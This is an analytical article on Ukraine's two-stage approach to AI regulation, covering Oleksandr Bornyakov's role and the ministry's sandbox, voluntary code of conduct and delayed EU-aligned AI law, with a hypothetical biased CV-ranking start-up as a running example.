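# Oleksandr Bornyakov and Ukraine's bottom-up approach to AI regulation

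## Who is Oleksandr Bornyakov, and what AI policy did he present?

Oleksandr Bornyakov (also spelled Borniakov) is a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur and former official. He became a deputy minister at the Ministry of Digital Transformation in October 2019 and ran it as acting minister from 14 January to 16 July 2026. The ministry, founded in 2019, leads Ukraine's policy on artificial intelligence. In October 2023 it announced that it would regulate AI in two steps. Companies would first get voluntary tools and guidance, and after two or three years Ukraine would move to a binding law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The ministry calls this the bottom-up approach. Bornyakov and his minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, were among the officials who promoted it publicly.

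### From advertising technology to government

Bornyakov came to the ministry from business. In 2007 he founded SoftTechnics, a software company that the Chicago firm Intersog later bought, and in 2008 he founded VertaMedia, a platform for earning money from video advertising. He also co-founded the company Clickky and the business incubator WannaBiz, according to Muravskyi's *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation*. He sat on the Odesa regional council from 2010 and the city council from 2015, and chaired the commission on information technology at each.

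His first brief at the ministry was to improve conditions for technology businesses. The main result was Diia.City, a special legal and tax regime for IT companies that opened in February 2022. Companies that join pay lower taxes, can hire people under an alternative to ordinary employment, and get instruments for venture investment and guarantees for their intellectual property. In a farewell post that ZN.UA's *В.о. глави Мінцифри пішов у відставку* reported in July 2026, Bornyakov said the regime had more than 4,500 resident companies and 187,000 specialists, with over 93 billion hryvnias paid in taxes. This total does not measure how much tax revenue the regime added, because some of those companies would have paid tax in Ukraine anyway.

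Diia.City is probably the closest precedent in his record for the AI plan, since in both cases the ministry began with a voluntary offer to companies. The incentives are quite different, however. Companies join Diia.City for lower taxes now, whereas the voluntary AI tools mostly prepare them for duties they do not yet have.

By January 2026 Bornyakov was deputy minister for European integration, an area that includes copying EU law. That month Fedorov left to become defence minister, and the cabinet temporarily gave Bornyakov his duties by order No. 16-r of 14 January, according to UNN's *The government appointed an interim head of the Ministry of Digital Transformation* (2026). A full appointment needed a vote in parliament. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?* reports that people in the ministry and in politics expected him to be appointed eventually, but that a campaign of criticism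 against him, and later against Fedorov, made it harder to find the votes. The disputes it names concerned particular digital systems and the gambling market, not AI regulation. On 16 July parliament instead chose Oksana Ferchuk, until then a deputy defence minister, according to Censor.NET's *Rada appoints Deputy Defence Minister Ferchuk to head Digital Transformation Ministry* (2026).

Bornyakov found a new post within weeks. Glavcom's *Ексзаступник Мінцифри Борняков отримав нову посаду* (2026) reported on 6 August that he had become head of the supervisory board of Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster. He announced three priorities, none of which concerns the rules for civilian AI: better use of grants, more private investment and easier access to foreign markets.

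### The European law at the end of the plan

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the harm their use could do. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation of people's behaviour, and building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, decide on access to education or public benefits, or serve as safety components in products like medical devices. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Organisations that use these systems also have duties. A third group of systems has only transparency duties, which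 include telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. Most other uses carry no new obligations. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, fall under separate rules. Breaches of the Act can lead to heavy fines.

The Act also applies to companies outside the Union that sell into it. A Kyiv company whose software ranks job applicants for a German employer is therefore subject to the high-risk rules, whatever Ukrainian law requires. If the company sells the same software only in Ukraine, those rules don't apply, and the ministry's plan relies on voluntary measures for now.

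### The two stages

The founding document is a short set of slides from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні* (Roadmap for the regulation of artificial intelligence in Ukraine). Its first stage, lasting two to three years, is meant to give businesses tools to prepare for future requirements, teach citizens about the subject, and give the state time to understand the market and its risks and to build a regulator able to apply a law. The planned tools include codes of conduct, guidance, a method for assessing risks to human rights, and a regulatory sandbox, where products are tested under supervision against future requirements.

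In the second stage, Ukraine would begin to adopt the content of the AI Act, possibly in portions, with the most demanding provisions phased in gradually. The ministry expected the EU to formally demand this at about the same time, because Ukraine would eventually have to adopt the Act as a condition of integration. Adopting the Act was therefore the plan from the start, even though the EU had not yet settled its final text in October 2023.

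This is in slight tension with another principle in the Roadmap, that Ukraine should avoid being among the first to regulate and should learn from others' mistakes. The same slides rule out standards that contradict the AI Act and requirements borrowed from other countries' laws. Experience from elsewhere was therefore unlikely to change the rules themselves much. By waiting, Ukraine could mostly learn how to apply the European rules, in what order, and at what cost to companies.

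The much longer *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (Rumiantsev, 2024) followed in June 2024. It gives the approach three equally ranked goals: competitive businesses, protection of human rights, and European integration. It reports that Ukrainian discussions had also considered relying on existing legislation, with no special AI law, instead of the two-stage approach. Ukraine was officially involved in the subject before the Roadmap, taking part in 2020 and 2021 in a Council of Europe committee that examined whether AI needed legal rules.

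### What Bornyakov argued at the launches

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine presented the Roadmap on 6 October 2023. Its *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023) includes statements from Fedorov and Bornyakov. Fedorov spoke of Ukraine leading the world in AI and of the technology's military uses. Bornyakov described how a "culture of business self-regulation" would come about. Companies would sign voluntary codes of conduct, learn about the approach and its stages from a White Paper, and use general and sectoral recommendations to prepare for the law.

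Bornyakov used "self-regulation" to mean something closer to practice for later legal rules, whereas industries often use it to mean a permanent substitute for law. He said that signed codes "will testify to the ethical use of AI by companies", but a signature shows only that a company has made a promise. Whether its systems treat people fairly depends on what the company does after signing and on whether anyone checks.

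Bornyakov made his fullest argument with the White Paper on 25 June 2024, in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024). "Any drastic moves regarding innovation may slow down the development of the sector," he said, so the ministry had chosen a soft approach of preparing companies first and then adopting a law analogous to the European one. His argument was about timing. He did not object to the content of the AI Act, and he committed Ukraine to a similar law.

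The argument's premise is plausible for a small company without a legal department, but Bornyakov said only that the damage "may" occur and gave no estimate of it. The argument is weaker for exporters. A company that sells into the EU must meet the EU's requirements on the EU's timetable, so Ukraine's gradual approach helps it prepare but gives extra time to comply only to companies that sell within Ukraine.

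His statement left out the risks to their customers. In the White Paper, Rumiantsev warns that AI can absorb existing prejudices and carry them into decisions on hiring, state aid or loans. He concludes that protecting people requires binding, comprehensive regulation, which the plan leaves to the second stage. By that reasoning, people would lack the main protection until then. The White Paper's partial answer is that existing law still applies in the meantime, in particular the right under data protection law to be protected from automated decisions with legal consequences. A rejected loan applicant could invoke that right afterwards, but it does not oblige the lender to test the system for bias beforehand, as a law on the European model would.

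Public hostility to regulation does not explain the choice either. In a Kantar survey that Rumiantsev cites, 45% of Ukrainians thought an AI law was necessary, 14% opposed one, and 41% were undecided.

Bornyakov took the same position in 2026. Muravskyi quotes an interview in which he described the state's role towards digital business as "not that of a punitive regulator, but of a partner". The state would set clear boundaries of security and trust and leave companies as free as possible to innovate. This describes an attitude more than a policy, and it leaves open what happens to a company that crosses a boundary.

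### AI inside the government

Running the ministry made Bornyakov a promoter of AI as well as one of its prospective regulators. Muravskyi also quotes his goal of making Ukraine one of the world's top three countries in using AI-based solutions by 2030. Bornyakov named three means of getting there: infrastructure, a national large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), and practical AI products for the state and its citizens.

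One of those products was Diia.AI, an AI agent for public services, which he announced at the ministry's 2026 summit. Glavnoe's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services* (2026) links it to the ministry's idea of an "Agentic State", in which digital services act as an assistant that approaches citizens unprompted. He also announced a voice version of the ministry's AI consultant for its telephone hotline. According to dev.ua's *The state gets a voice* (2026), the written version had processed more than 90% of requests, though the share it answered correctly could be quite different.

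Bornyakov described one of these projects to the news outlet Apostrophe in April 2026. According to dev.ua's *Штучний інтелект робить табличку по кожному рішенню уряду*, the government was testing a system that reads each government decision and fills in a table rating its effects on citizens and business as positive, neutral or negative. Bornyakov wanted to extend the system to draft laws, to show which financial or industrial groups, people or businesses would gain from a bill. He predicted that the prime minister and the speaker of parliament would eventually receive such a brief on every government decision and every bill.

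He added that nobody could rely on the output completely. That caution is sensible, but it covers only accuracy. Politicians often disagree about who benefits from a law, yet the system has to answer that question with one of three marks in a table. A reader of the brief would want to know what assumptions the system made and whether an official had checked them. In dev.ua's report, Bornyakov describes an automatic process that is still being tested, but the report gives no details about the assumptions or any checks.

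### Whose plan was it?

Bornyakov presented the bottom-up approach, but there is little evidence that he devised it. The White Paper attributes the Roadmap to the ministry's Expert Committee on AI. According to the ministry's 2023 announcement, the committee members who took part came from business, science and education. The slides list no author. The White Paper's Ukrainian original, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* (2024), lists Hordii Rumiantsev as the person responsible for developing the material. Fedorov wrote the foreword, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and UK Dev, the British government's development programme, supported the work.

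Neither the White Paper nor Bornyakov's launch statement placed a legal duty on any company. The White Paper describes itself as analytical material proposing an approach, and expressly not as a public policy document as defined in Ukraine's law on law-making. The June 2024 text was a version for consultation, with a final one to follow. AGORA's *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives it an "enacted" date of 26 June 2024, although nothing was enacted.

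Fedorov seems to have made the argument about drastic moves publicly before Bornyakov did. In an article for the Atlantic Council, *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, Fedorov wrote that rapid regulation of fast-moving fields is always risky and that Ukraine preferred "a soft approach". The article is undated, but it describes the policy overview for businesses as still to come, which places it before the White Paper's launch in June 2024. Ekonomichna Pravda attributes much of the ministry's influence to Fedorov's political standing and his direct line to President Zelensky, and describes Bornyakov as a member of his team who would have continued its course. When an interviewer asked whether Fedorov still had influence over the ministry after leaving it, Bornyakov preferred to call it "strategic synergy", according to dev.ua's *I wouldn't call it influence, but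 strategic synergy*.

ZN.UA reports, however, that Bornyakov counted the creation of an AI committee among the results of his seven years. This was apparently the committee that drew up the Roadmap. If so, he helped to set up the body that designed the approach, and a deputy minister responsible for the technology industry would normally have had a say in what it produced. Published documents rarely show that kind of influence. Based on what they do show, Bornyakov deserves credit for organising and advocating the policy, the committee for designing it, Rumiantsev for its detailed text, and Fedorov for the political decision.

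## How do the voluntary tools work, and what have they delivered?

The White Paper set out voluntary tools for companies to use roughly in order. A company would assess its product's effect on human rights, then apply to the sandbox or, if it was not accepted, turn to a legal advisory platform. It could also label the product, follow published guidance and sign a code of conduct. By December 2026 the sandbox, the guidance and the code existed. The ministry offered the rights assessment mainly as part of a sandbox audit, and there is little sign that the advisory platform or the labels ever came into use.

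Suppose, for example, that a five-person start-up in Kyiv sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. It trained the software on its clients' past hiring decisions. If those clients tended to pass over women returning from parental leave, the software has probably learned to do the same. All the start-up's customers are in Ukraine, so the EU AI Act does not apply to it.

### Rating the effect on human rights

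The start-up's first step would be an impact assessment, a set of questions that ends in a rating of low, medium or high. The other tools depend on this rating, which helps decide who enters the sandbox and what advice a company needs. A company could do the assessment alone, but Rumiantsev thought the state's help was extremely important. He considered it harder than assessing how a product handles personal data.

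The ministry planned to adapt existing methods, above all HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's procedure for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA has four parts: the assessor studies the setting where the system will be used, consults people it may affect, rates each possible harm by its gravity, reach, reversibility and likelihood, and draws up a plan to reduce it. For the CV software, the assessor would want to know whether employers reject low-ranked applicants without reading their CVs, and whether rejected applicants can have their applications reconsidered. The assessor would probably give a medium or high rating, and the plan might include comparing the scores of men and women with similar experience.

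The ministry's *Regulation* scheduled Ukraine's part in a HUDERIA pilot for 2023–2024 and the adaptation of the method for 2024–2026. In December 2025, *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025), an official entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still listed the adaptation as under way. Neither reports what the pilot found.

### The sandbox

Checks in the sandbox cover all future legal requirements, not just human rights, with the EU AI Act as the standard. Rumiantsev expected places to be scarce and wanted them to go mainly to products with a medium or high impact, with some preference for start-ups and smaller companies. Officials would also get practice evaluating products before they had to supervise a market.

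The government approved the sandbox in autumn 2024, as Komersant Ukrainian's *The government has given the go-ahead to launch Sandbox* (2024) reported. It opened in June 2025. According to the ministry's *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* (2025), the team needed the months in between to design the project, set up online accounts and recruit experts. The sandbox, which the ministry runs with the Ukrainian Startup Fund, also accepts blockchain products.

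Participants get a free legal, technical and business audit. The legal part can include a HUDERIA assessment and a check against the AI Act, while the technical experts look at data quality, the model's performance and security. The start-up in the example would probably gain a good deal from this, since a lawyer would take it through the European high-risk rules and a technical expert might find the bias in its training data. It would then receive recommendations but would not have to follow them, and it could keep selling the software unchanged in Ukraine, subject to existing law.

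By November 2025 the sandbox had received more than 30 applications and two companies had completed testing. The first was Artellence, which analyses data from open sources and has built its own facial recognition system, according to the ministry's *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox* (2025). The government then opened the sandbox to sole traders and to teams with only a concept and a technical description, as the ministry announced in *Sandbox is becoming more accessible for developers and startups* (2025). By June 2026 the sandbox had received more than 80 applications and 15 companies had completed testing, the ministry reported in *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026). Later that month the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) gave the ministry's figures as 90 applications, 15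 audited products and 23 experts.

That is about one audit for every six applications, a reasonable first year for a pilot but a small part of the industry. The survey Rumiantsev used to describe Ukraine's AI sector covered 219 companies, and 15 is about 7% of that.

Bornyakov seems to have discussed the sandbox in more detail than any other tool. At the launch, he said that complying with EU law would let start-ups grow, attract foreign investors and enter new markets, according to the ministry's *Free audit and consultations for innovative startups* (2025). He named four measures of success in comments reported in dev.ua's *These are practitioners who have from 6 to 20 years of experience*: the investment that start-ups attract, how ready their technology is for the market, their own opinion of the help they received, and how many of their products government services adopt. He also hoped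 to find "bottlenecks that we need to take into account" in the future law.

None of the four measures would show whether a product had become less likely to harm anyone. The CV start-up could raise money, launch, praise its advisers and win a government contract while its rankings stayed biased. Fedorov similarly said at the launch that he wanted legislation "based on the experience and needs of tech startups", and neither he nor Bornyakov described a way for job applicants or borrowers to contribute theirs. The ministry's account of the first year gives no results even for Bornyakov's own measures, and it mentions concrete improvements to products without numbers or examples.

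Outsiders cannot fill this gap, because test results, including any risks the experts identify, stay confidential to the company. The rule is understandable, since few start-ups would apply if the ministry published their weaknesses. But the public cannot know, for example, whether the experts found a problem in Artellence's facial recognition or whether the company fixed it. The ministry tells start-ups that a positive assessment is a clear signal to international funds that a product is compliant and secure. Investors have reason for some caution, since no EU authority has to accept the Ukrainian experts' opinion.

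The pilot was due to end in October 2026. The ministry had said it would make the sandbox permanent if results were good and companies still wanted it. The team must give the cabinet a report with proposals for legislation by the end of 2026. No decision on the sandbox's future appears to be public yet.

### Companies that don't get in

Rumiantsev expected the sandbox to turn many companies away and proposed the legal advisory platform for them. A company would complete the impact assessment and receive recommendations suited to the result. Its own lawyers could implement these, or a law firm could help for free.

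This would suit the CV start-up well, as it has no lawyer, but it is the tool with the least to show so far. The official OECD entry of December 2025 does not list it among current instruments, and the ministry's timetable does not include it. In March 2026, *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, by the Ukrainian lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), still described it as something that the White Paper "anticipates". Some of the roughly 75 applicants without a completed audit may still have been in the queue, but the others had no comparable alternative. This weakens Bornyakov's case for preparing companies first, since small firms need the most help.

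Voluntary labelling has made similarly little visible progress. A developer would fill in a web form describing the system's training data, its algorithms and its "decision space", meaning the range of outputs it can produce. The developer could also add details on privacy, human monitoring and measures against bias. The form would then generate a label for the company's website, and the full disclosure would be available as open data.

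Rumiantsev compared this to food labelling, but an AI developer would choose how much to disclose, while food producers generally have to list their ingredients. The CV start-up could truthfully state that it trained on "historical recruitment data" and produces a score from 1 to 100, and leave the section on bias empty. Rumiantsev said clearly that a label would not be a certificate, though a hurried customer might well mistake it for one. Under the timetable, labelling runs from 2023 to 2026, but the OECD entry does not list it among the tools in use, and there is no sign of a product carrying the label.

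### Guidance for particular sectors

The ministry has been much more productive with written guidance. It first issued recommendations for the media, and it wrote others on personal data with the parliamentary ombudsman's office. By December 2025 there were also guides for developers, universities, schools, civil servants, advertisers and people working with intellectual property. The ministry was still preparing guides for lawyers, courts and human resources departments. The guide for lawyers was probably out by March 2026, since Kozhukhar and Petrenko mention guidance for legal professionals.

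The missing guide on human resources would have been the most useful one for the CV start-up. The start-up could instead use the developers' guide of June 2025, *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем* (Recommendations on the responsible development of systems), which has chapters on assessing the impact on human rights, preventing discrimination and organising competent human oversight. This is a fair substitute if a developer reads it and has the skills to apply it, but the ministry has not shown how many developers do.

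Guidance is also the tool most likely to last. Rumiantsev expected sector guides to "survive" the future law in updated form, because a general AI law cannot cover every question a school or newsroom will have.

### The code of conduct

Fourteen companies signed the ministry's *Voluntary Code of Conduct*, dated 16 December 2024. They were Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe, Preply, Uklon, LUN, YouScan, LetsData, Valtech, WINSTARS.AI, DroneUA, EVE.calls, Gametree.me and BlueBird. Their products include a writing assistant, a taxi app, a property search site and drone systems, though the code excludes national security and defence. A year later, there were still fourteen signatories.

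The code has eight principles: managing risk, safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight, raising awareness, and respect for intellectual property. Companies can choose from a list of measures under each principle. Some measures, such as checking the training data for bias, would make a real difference to the CV software. The principle on human oversight gives users the right to challenge decisions with serious consequences for them, but the code defines a user as someone who interacts with the service. An applicant who emails a CV to an employer may never do that, and so may not have this right despite having the most at stake.

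Compliance is easy. During the code's initial phase, which has no stated end date, a company complies if it carries out at least one of the listed examples and describes it in a report. Read literally, the code requires one example in total, not one for each principle. The start-up could comply fully by adding a notice that AI ranks the applications and reporting this under transparency, without examining its rankings.

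Signatories also promised to support a self-regulatory organisation, which fourteen companies founded on 30 June 2025. The founders include Yieldy, a software firm, in place of BlueBird. The founding memorandum (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025) gives each member one vote. The secretariat consists of the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian NGO that helped to initiate the code, and the IT Ukraine Association, an industry body. By 31 January each year, companies must send the secretariat a report on the previous year. The secretariat reviews the reports and can issue warnings and demand corrections. If a company ignores these or repeatedly breaks the code, the secretariat can ask the members to expel it, which takes a simple majority of those voting.

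Bornyakov welcomed the new organisation in the IT Ukraine Association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025). He said that self-regulation let companies be "among the first to adopt high standards for AI products", which would increase trust among investors, partners and clients. He added that the state would support this with recommendations and later spread the best practices across the market. As in his comments on the sandbox, he described the benefits to companies. dev.ua's *Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe, Preply and 10 other IT companies have signed* made a stronger claim for citizens, who would be able to use the signatories' products "without risks". No code could remove all risk, and a company can satisfy this one with a single measure.

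### Can reputation enforce a promise?

No court or regulator can enforce the code. Rumiantsev expected companies to keep their word to protect their reputations, and suggested monitoring them through voluntary reports or quarterly meetings. The usual objection is that a company can sign for the publicity and change nothing. To answer it, the ministry would need a way for outsiders to see how companies behave, and consequences for those that behave badly.

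The reporting system gives outsiders little information. Under the code, companies share their yearly reports with one another and owe the public only "materials" about their activities, such as blog posts, although the IT Ukraine Association described the reports as public. In the report template, companies list the titles of their policy documents on each principle and the dates they last reviewed them, but they are not asked for error rates, bias test results or numbers of complaints. The template also has no field for violations, though the memorandum requires companies to report any they find. Confirmation by an independent third party is optional, and companies include only the principles they worked on that year. The first reports were due on 31 January 2026, and none appears to be public.

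Even with better reports, reputation would protect some people more than others. Someone who distrusts Grammarly or Preply can stop using it. But employers choose the software that ranks job applicants, and an employer who is happy with the shortlist may never notice who is missing from it. Reputation probably works best where the customer is also the person at risk, or where a foreign partner demands proof of responsible practice. It is weakest in hiring, lending and state aid.

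In arguing for a regulator, Rumiantsev wrote that a legal ban together with the right to go to court is not effective in the digital sector, because without a prompt order to stop, the violation happens again. If a binding ban is too weak without a regulator, a voluntary promise must be even weaker.

He does not really dispute this. He defends soft law by saying "we do not currently have a better tool", partly because the state will probably lack the money for a regulator. He also argues that a premature law would protect few people, since the state could not track all the offenders, and that well-prepared companies would do more for human rights. These are fair reasons to have a code before a law, but they do not explain why the code requires so little. Public reports, a required bias test for products that make decisions about people, and a way for the public to complain to the secretariat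 would cost the state little. These requirements might have put some companies off signing, and the ministry may have preferred fourteen signatures on a weak code to three on a strong one. But it has not made that argument publicly, and the number of signatories has not grown enough to support it.

### The offer to large AI platforms

The White Paper also proposes a way to handle complaints about the foreign companies whose models many Ukrainians use. A person who believed an AI service had violated their rights would complain to a Ukrainian NGO. The NGO would check whether the service had broken the platform's own terms of use and, if so, pass the complaint to the platform for priority review. CEDEM and Digital Security Lab had agreed in principle to do this work.

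The idea comes from the "trusted flaggers" in the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges online platforms to give priority to reports from approved organisations. Platforms had no such obligation in Ukraine, so the Ukrainian version needed each platform's consent. It would still have given users someone local to complain to and reduced the number of baseless complaints platforms received.

Rumiantsev claimed far more for it, concluding that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. He based this on a December 2023 market study in which the largest firms held 84% of the global market for generative AI models and platforms.

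The four firms' 84% market share does not mean the agreements would cover 84% of violations, because market share does not measure harm. A chatbot may draft a million emails without violating anyone's rights, while a small company's CV software could treat thousands of applicants unfairly. The figure also leaves out non-generative AI, including many systems for credit scoring and facial recognition. If, hypothetically, 40 of 100 violations in a year involved generative AI and the four firms' services accounted for 84% of those 40, the agreements would cover about 34 of the 100.

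The real number would probably be even lower. People often do not know that an AI system made a decision about them, so they do not complain. And if the CV start-up built its product on OpenAI's model, OpenAI could cut off the start-up's access for breaking the terms of use but could not reopen the hiring decision. An agreement would help in such a case only by getting someone at the platform to read the complaint sooner.

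It seems unlikely that any of the four companies signed. The AI section of CEDEM's annual report for 2025 covers the code, the self-regulatory organisation and several training programmes, but no agreement with an AI platform. In March 2026 Kozhukhar and Petrenko still described the scheme as a proposal. A confidential agreement is possible, but it would be of little use because people would have to know about the complaints service to use it.

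## Why was a binding law postponed, and how close is one now?

In early December 2026 Ukraine had no AI law, and no government bill appeared to have reached parliament. A working group began work on one in June, and a government plan requires the ministry to send a bill to the cabinet by the end of the year. The ministry is therefore ending the voluntary first stage roughly on time, but it began work on the law about two years later than planned.

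Bornyakov's brief public argument for waiting was that drastic moves might slow the sector down. Rumiantsev makes fuller arguments in the White Paper, and they vary widely in strength.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

Rumiantsev argues that most digital laws extended rules that already existed offline. E-commerce law drew on the law of trade, and data protection law developed gradually as databases replaced paper files. AI in its present form had no offline version, so legislators were "starting almost from scratch". He thought it misguided for Ukraine to be among the first to try, and proposed instead to "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own."

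Many of the harms AI can cause are familiar to legislators, who have long experience with unfair hiring, unfair lending and unsafe products. An employer who turns away women returning from parental leave discriminates against them whether a manager or a program ranks the applicants. But legislators lack experience in testing AI systems, such as deciding how much bias in a ranking is too much. This seems a good reason to wait for technical standards, but a weaker reason to have no special rules at all.

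Events have supported Rumiantsev in one respect. In December 2024 Oleksandr Burmagin, a member of Ukraine's broadcasting council, described the ministry's reasoning in dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation is not in hurry*. The EU was still setting up its own system and might change its approach within a year or two, so Ukraine might have to rewrite anything it adopted early. The EU did change the Act in July 2026, when it signed a package known as the digital omnibus. This moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the technology lawyer Vladyslav Kaprytsia explains in *ШІ у вашому продукті* (2026). If Ukraine had copied the original text, including its dates, a start-up in Kyiv might now have duties that do not yet apply to one in Berlin.

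But Ukraine could have postponed the demanding duties too, and Rumiantsev himself suggested delaying some provisions. The EU postponed only some of its rules. Its first bans were due to apply from February 2025, and Kaprytsia notes that the duties to tell people they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content kept their date of 2 August 2026. These duties are among the cheaper rules to follow, and the novelty of AI doesn't explain why Ukraine had to wait for them too.

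### A regulator in wartime

Rumiantsev would probably answer that even a simple ban needs a regulator to enforce it. He considered it "extremely unlikely" that Ukraine could find the money and staff for one during the war. He noted that the British government intended to spend £10 million preparing its regulators for AI, and said Ukraine could not afford even a proportionate sum. Ukraine would also need a separate law to set up the regulator.

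This is probably the best argument for delay. A state that passes a law it cannot enforce mostly burdens the companies that obey it. But the British example supports a different conclusion, because that money was for existing regulators. Rumiantsev did not estimate what it would cost to give the job to an existing Ukrainian body.

Several EU countries have considered or chosen that route. The Research Service of Ukraine's parliament compares them in *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчого регулювання використання технологій штучного інтелекту* (2026), a background study that does not represent parliament's official position. Lithuania assigned supervision of the AI market to its communications regulator. A Czech bill would divide supervision among the central bank, the data protection office and the telecommunications office. Poland's bill would instead create a new commission.

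A regulator can also have a small staff. The EU's new team for overseeing AI companies has 38 specialists, according to InternetUA's *У ЄС з'явилася нова група для нагляду за компаніями зі ШІ* (2026), although national authorities do much of the other supervision. A few specialists inside an existing Ukrainian agency, with the power to stop the worst practices, would have been a weak regulator, but they would still have had more power than the secretariat of the voluntary code, which can at most ask the members to expel a company.

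### Would companies follow EU rules anyway?

Of the 219 Ukrainian AI companies in the survey Rumiantsev used, 125 (57%) had their headquarters abroad and 94 (43%) in Ukraine. The survey also listed 34 companies that built AI products jointly with others or supplied parts for them. He concluded that the industry worked mainly for international markets and that EU firms would avoid Ukrainian partners who did not meet EU requirements.

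He connected this to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies that sell in the EU to follow its rules elsewhere. If a product must meet strict standards in Germany, maintaining a second version for countries with looser rules may cost more than selling the German version everywhere.

Rumiantsev used these points mainly to decide what the future law should contain. He argued that Britain and Japan could design their own approach because they had large domestic markets and no plans to join the EU. Ukraine lacked a large market and planned to join, so in his view it should follow the EU. That is reasonable, but the same points are much less reassuring about the years before the law. A company with its headquarters abroad may be based in the United States, and the location of its headquarters does not show where its customers are. Rumiantsev does not say how many of the 219 companies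 sell in the EU.

The Brussels effect also works better for some duties than for others. Suppose the CV start-up from the previous section wins a German client. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to examine its training data for bias, and it will probably sell the corrected software in Kyiv as well. But the EU Act requires the German employer to have a competent person oversee the system. No AI law requires this of a Ukrainian employer, so applicants in Kyiv would be assessed by better software but without the same human oversight.

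Kaprytsia argues that the main risk for most Ukrainian service companies is contractual, because EU clients will pass their own obligations on to suppliers. He has no figures on how often this happens, but it is plausible, and it could extend those obligations to companies too small to interest a regulator.

Using the Brussels effect to defend the delay raises a further problem. If most companies will follow EU rules anyway, an early Ukrainian law would cost them little extra, and Bornyakov's worry about slowing the sector is much weaker. Otherwise, people in Ukraine have little protection while they wait for a law. The best case for delay is therefore that it helps small companies that sell only in Ukraine and would struggle to comply, but the Brussels effect is least likely to reach those companies.

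### What the EU asked for in April 2024

Rumiantsev's plan also had to satisfy the EU. In April 2024, EU representatives met with Ukraine and Moldova to explain how candidate countries should adopt EU law, including digital law. According to Rumiantsev, they told Ukraine to transpose the AI Act (write its content into national law) before joining the EU.

The Act will apply directly in Ukraine from the day the country joins the EU, but the EU side gave two reasons for not waiting until then. It did not want AI to go unregulated in the meantime, and it wanted Ukraine to have a supervisory body with some experience by accession. A regulator that opened on accession day would have to learn its job while companies were subject to the full rules.

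The EU side also ruled out using the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Ukraine later signed, as a substitute for the AI Act. The convention sets out general principles, whereas the AI Act contains detailed requirements for particular products and a system for supervising them.

The EU representatives set no date for the Ukrainian provisions to take effect, which Rumiantsev interpreted as leaving "some flexibility". He proposed using it to introduce the Act in parts. After the meeting, Ukraine could still delay, but a long delay was harder to justify. The body that Ukraine could not afford in 2024 would still need money, staff and time to gain experience before accession.

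### A timetable that kept moving

The Roadmap and the White Paper both scheduled drafting to start in 2024, after the EU had adopted its Act, so it would have overlapped with the voluntary first stage. Both chart a "possible" timeline, with Ukrainian drafts in 2024, 2026 and 2027 and partial steps of 20% and 50% of the Act. Neither explains what the percentages measure. The 20% step might cover only the definitions and bans, or it might include some of the expensive duties for high-risk systems, which would make it a very different law.

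By December 2024 the ministry had dropped its plan to start early. Burmagin told dev.ua that it now planned to begin drafting the law in 2027, so that business and society could first get used to responsible AI. But according to the Research Service, a government action plan approved in May 2025 requires the ministry to submit a bill to the cabinet in the fourth quarter of 2026.

In October 2025, the ministry gave another set of dates in *AI regulation* (2025), saying it would build a culture of self-regulation by 2027 and align legislation with EU standards by 2030. It attributed this schedule to the White Paper, whose own timeline ends in 2027. In June 2026 it returned to an earlier date, announcing that a working group would write the law that year, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*.

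Some of these dates are compatible, since a bill finished in 2026 could pass in 2028 and take full effect in 2030. But a company that believed what the ministry said in December 2024 would have expected drafting to start in 2027, and instead learned of a working group in June 2026. This matters because the ministry had offered predictability as one of the main benefits of its approach.

The final White Paper was supposed to provide that predictability. Rumiantsev invited comments for three months and expected the revised text to become an agreed guide for the state and business. No final version seems to have appeared. A copy of the Ukrainian text available in October 2025 was still labeled "version for consultation", and the ministry's page on AI regulation still relied on the June 2024 document in 2026.

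The first stage has kept closer to schedule. The two to three years planned for it ended by October 2026 if counted from the Roadmap, and will end by June 2027 if counted from the White Paper. Under the Roadmap, moving to the next stage also depended on companies having the tools they needed to prepare and on existing protections for citizens no longer being enough. The ministry does not appear to have published an assessment of either condition. Fifteen products have been audited in the sandbox and the code has fourteen signatures, so it would be hard to argue that the industry as a whole is ready.

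### The bill and the regulator in 2026

Preparation for EU membership seems to have done more than the voluntary tools to bring the law closer. In July 2025 the ministry began a project, supported by the European Commission, to align Ukraine's approach with the AI Act. The ministry reported that more than 150 people from ministries, parliament, the ombudsman's office, business and civil society attended the first workshops on 7 October. At the end of October it announced that Ukraine had joined the European AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how they apply the Act. Only EU member states vote there, so for now joining mainly lets Ukrainian officials learn from other countries' regulators.

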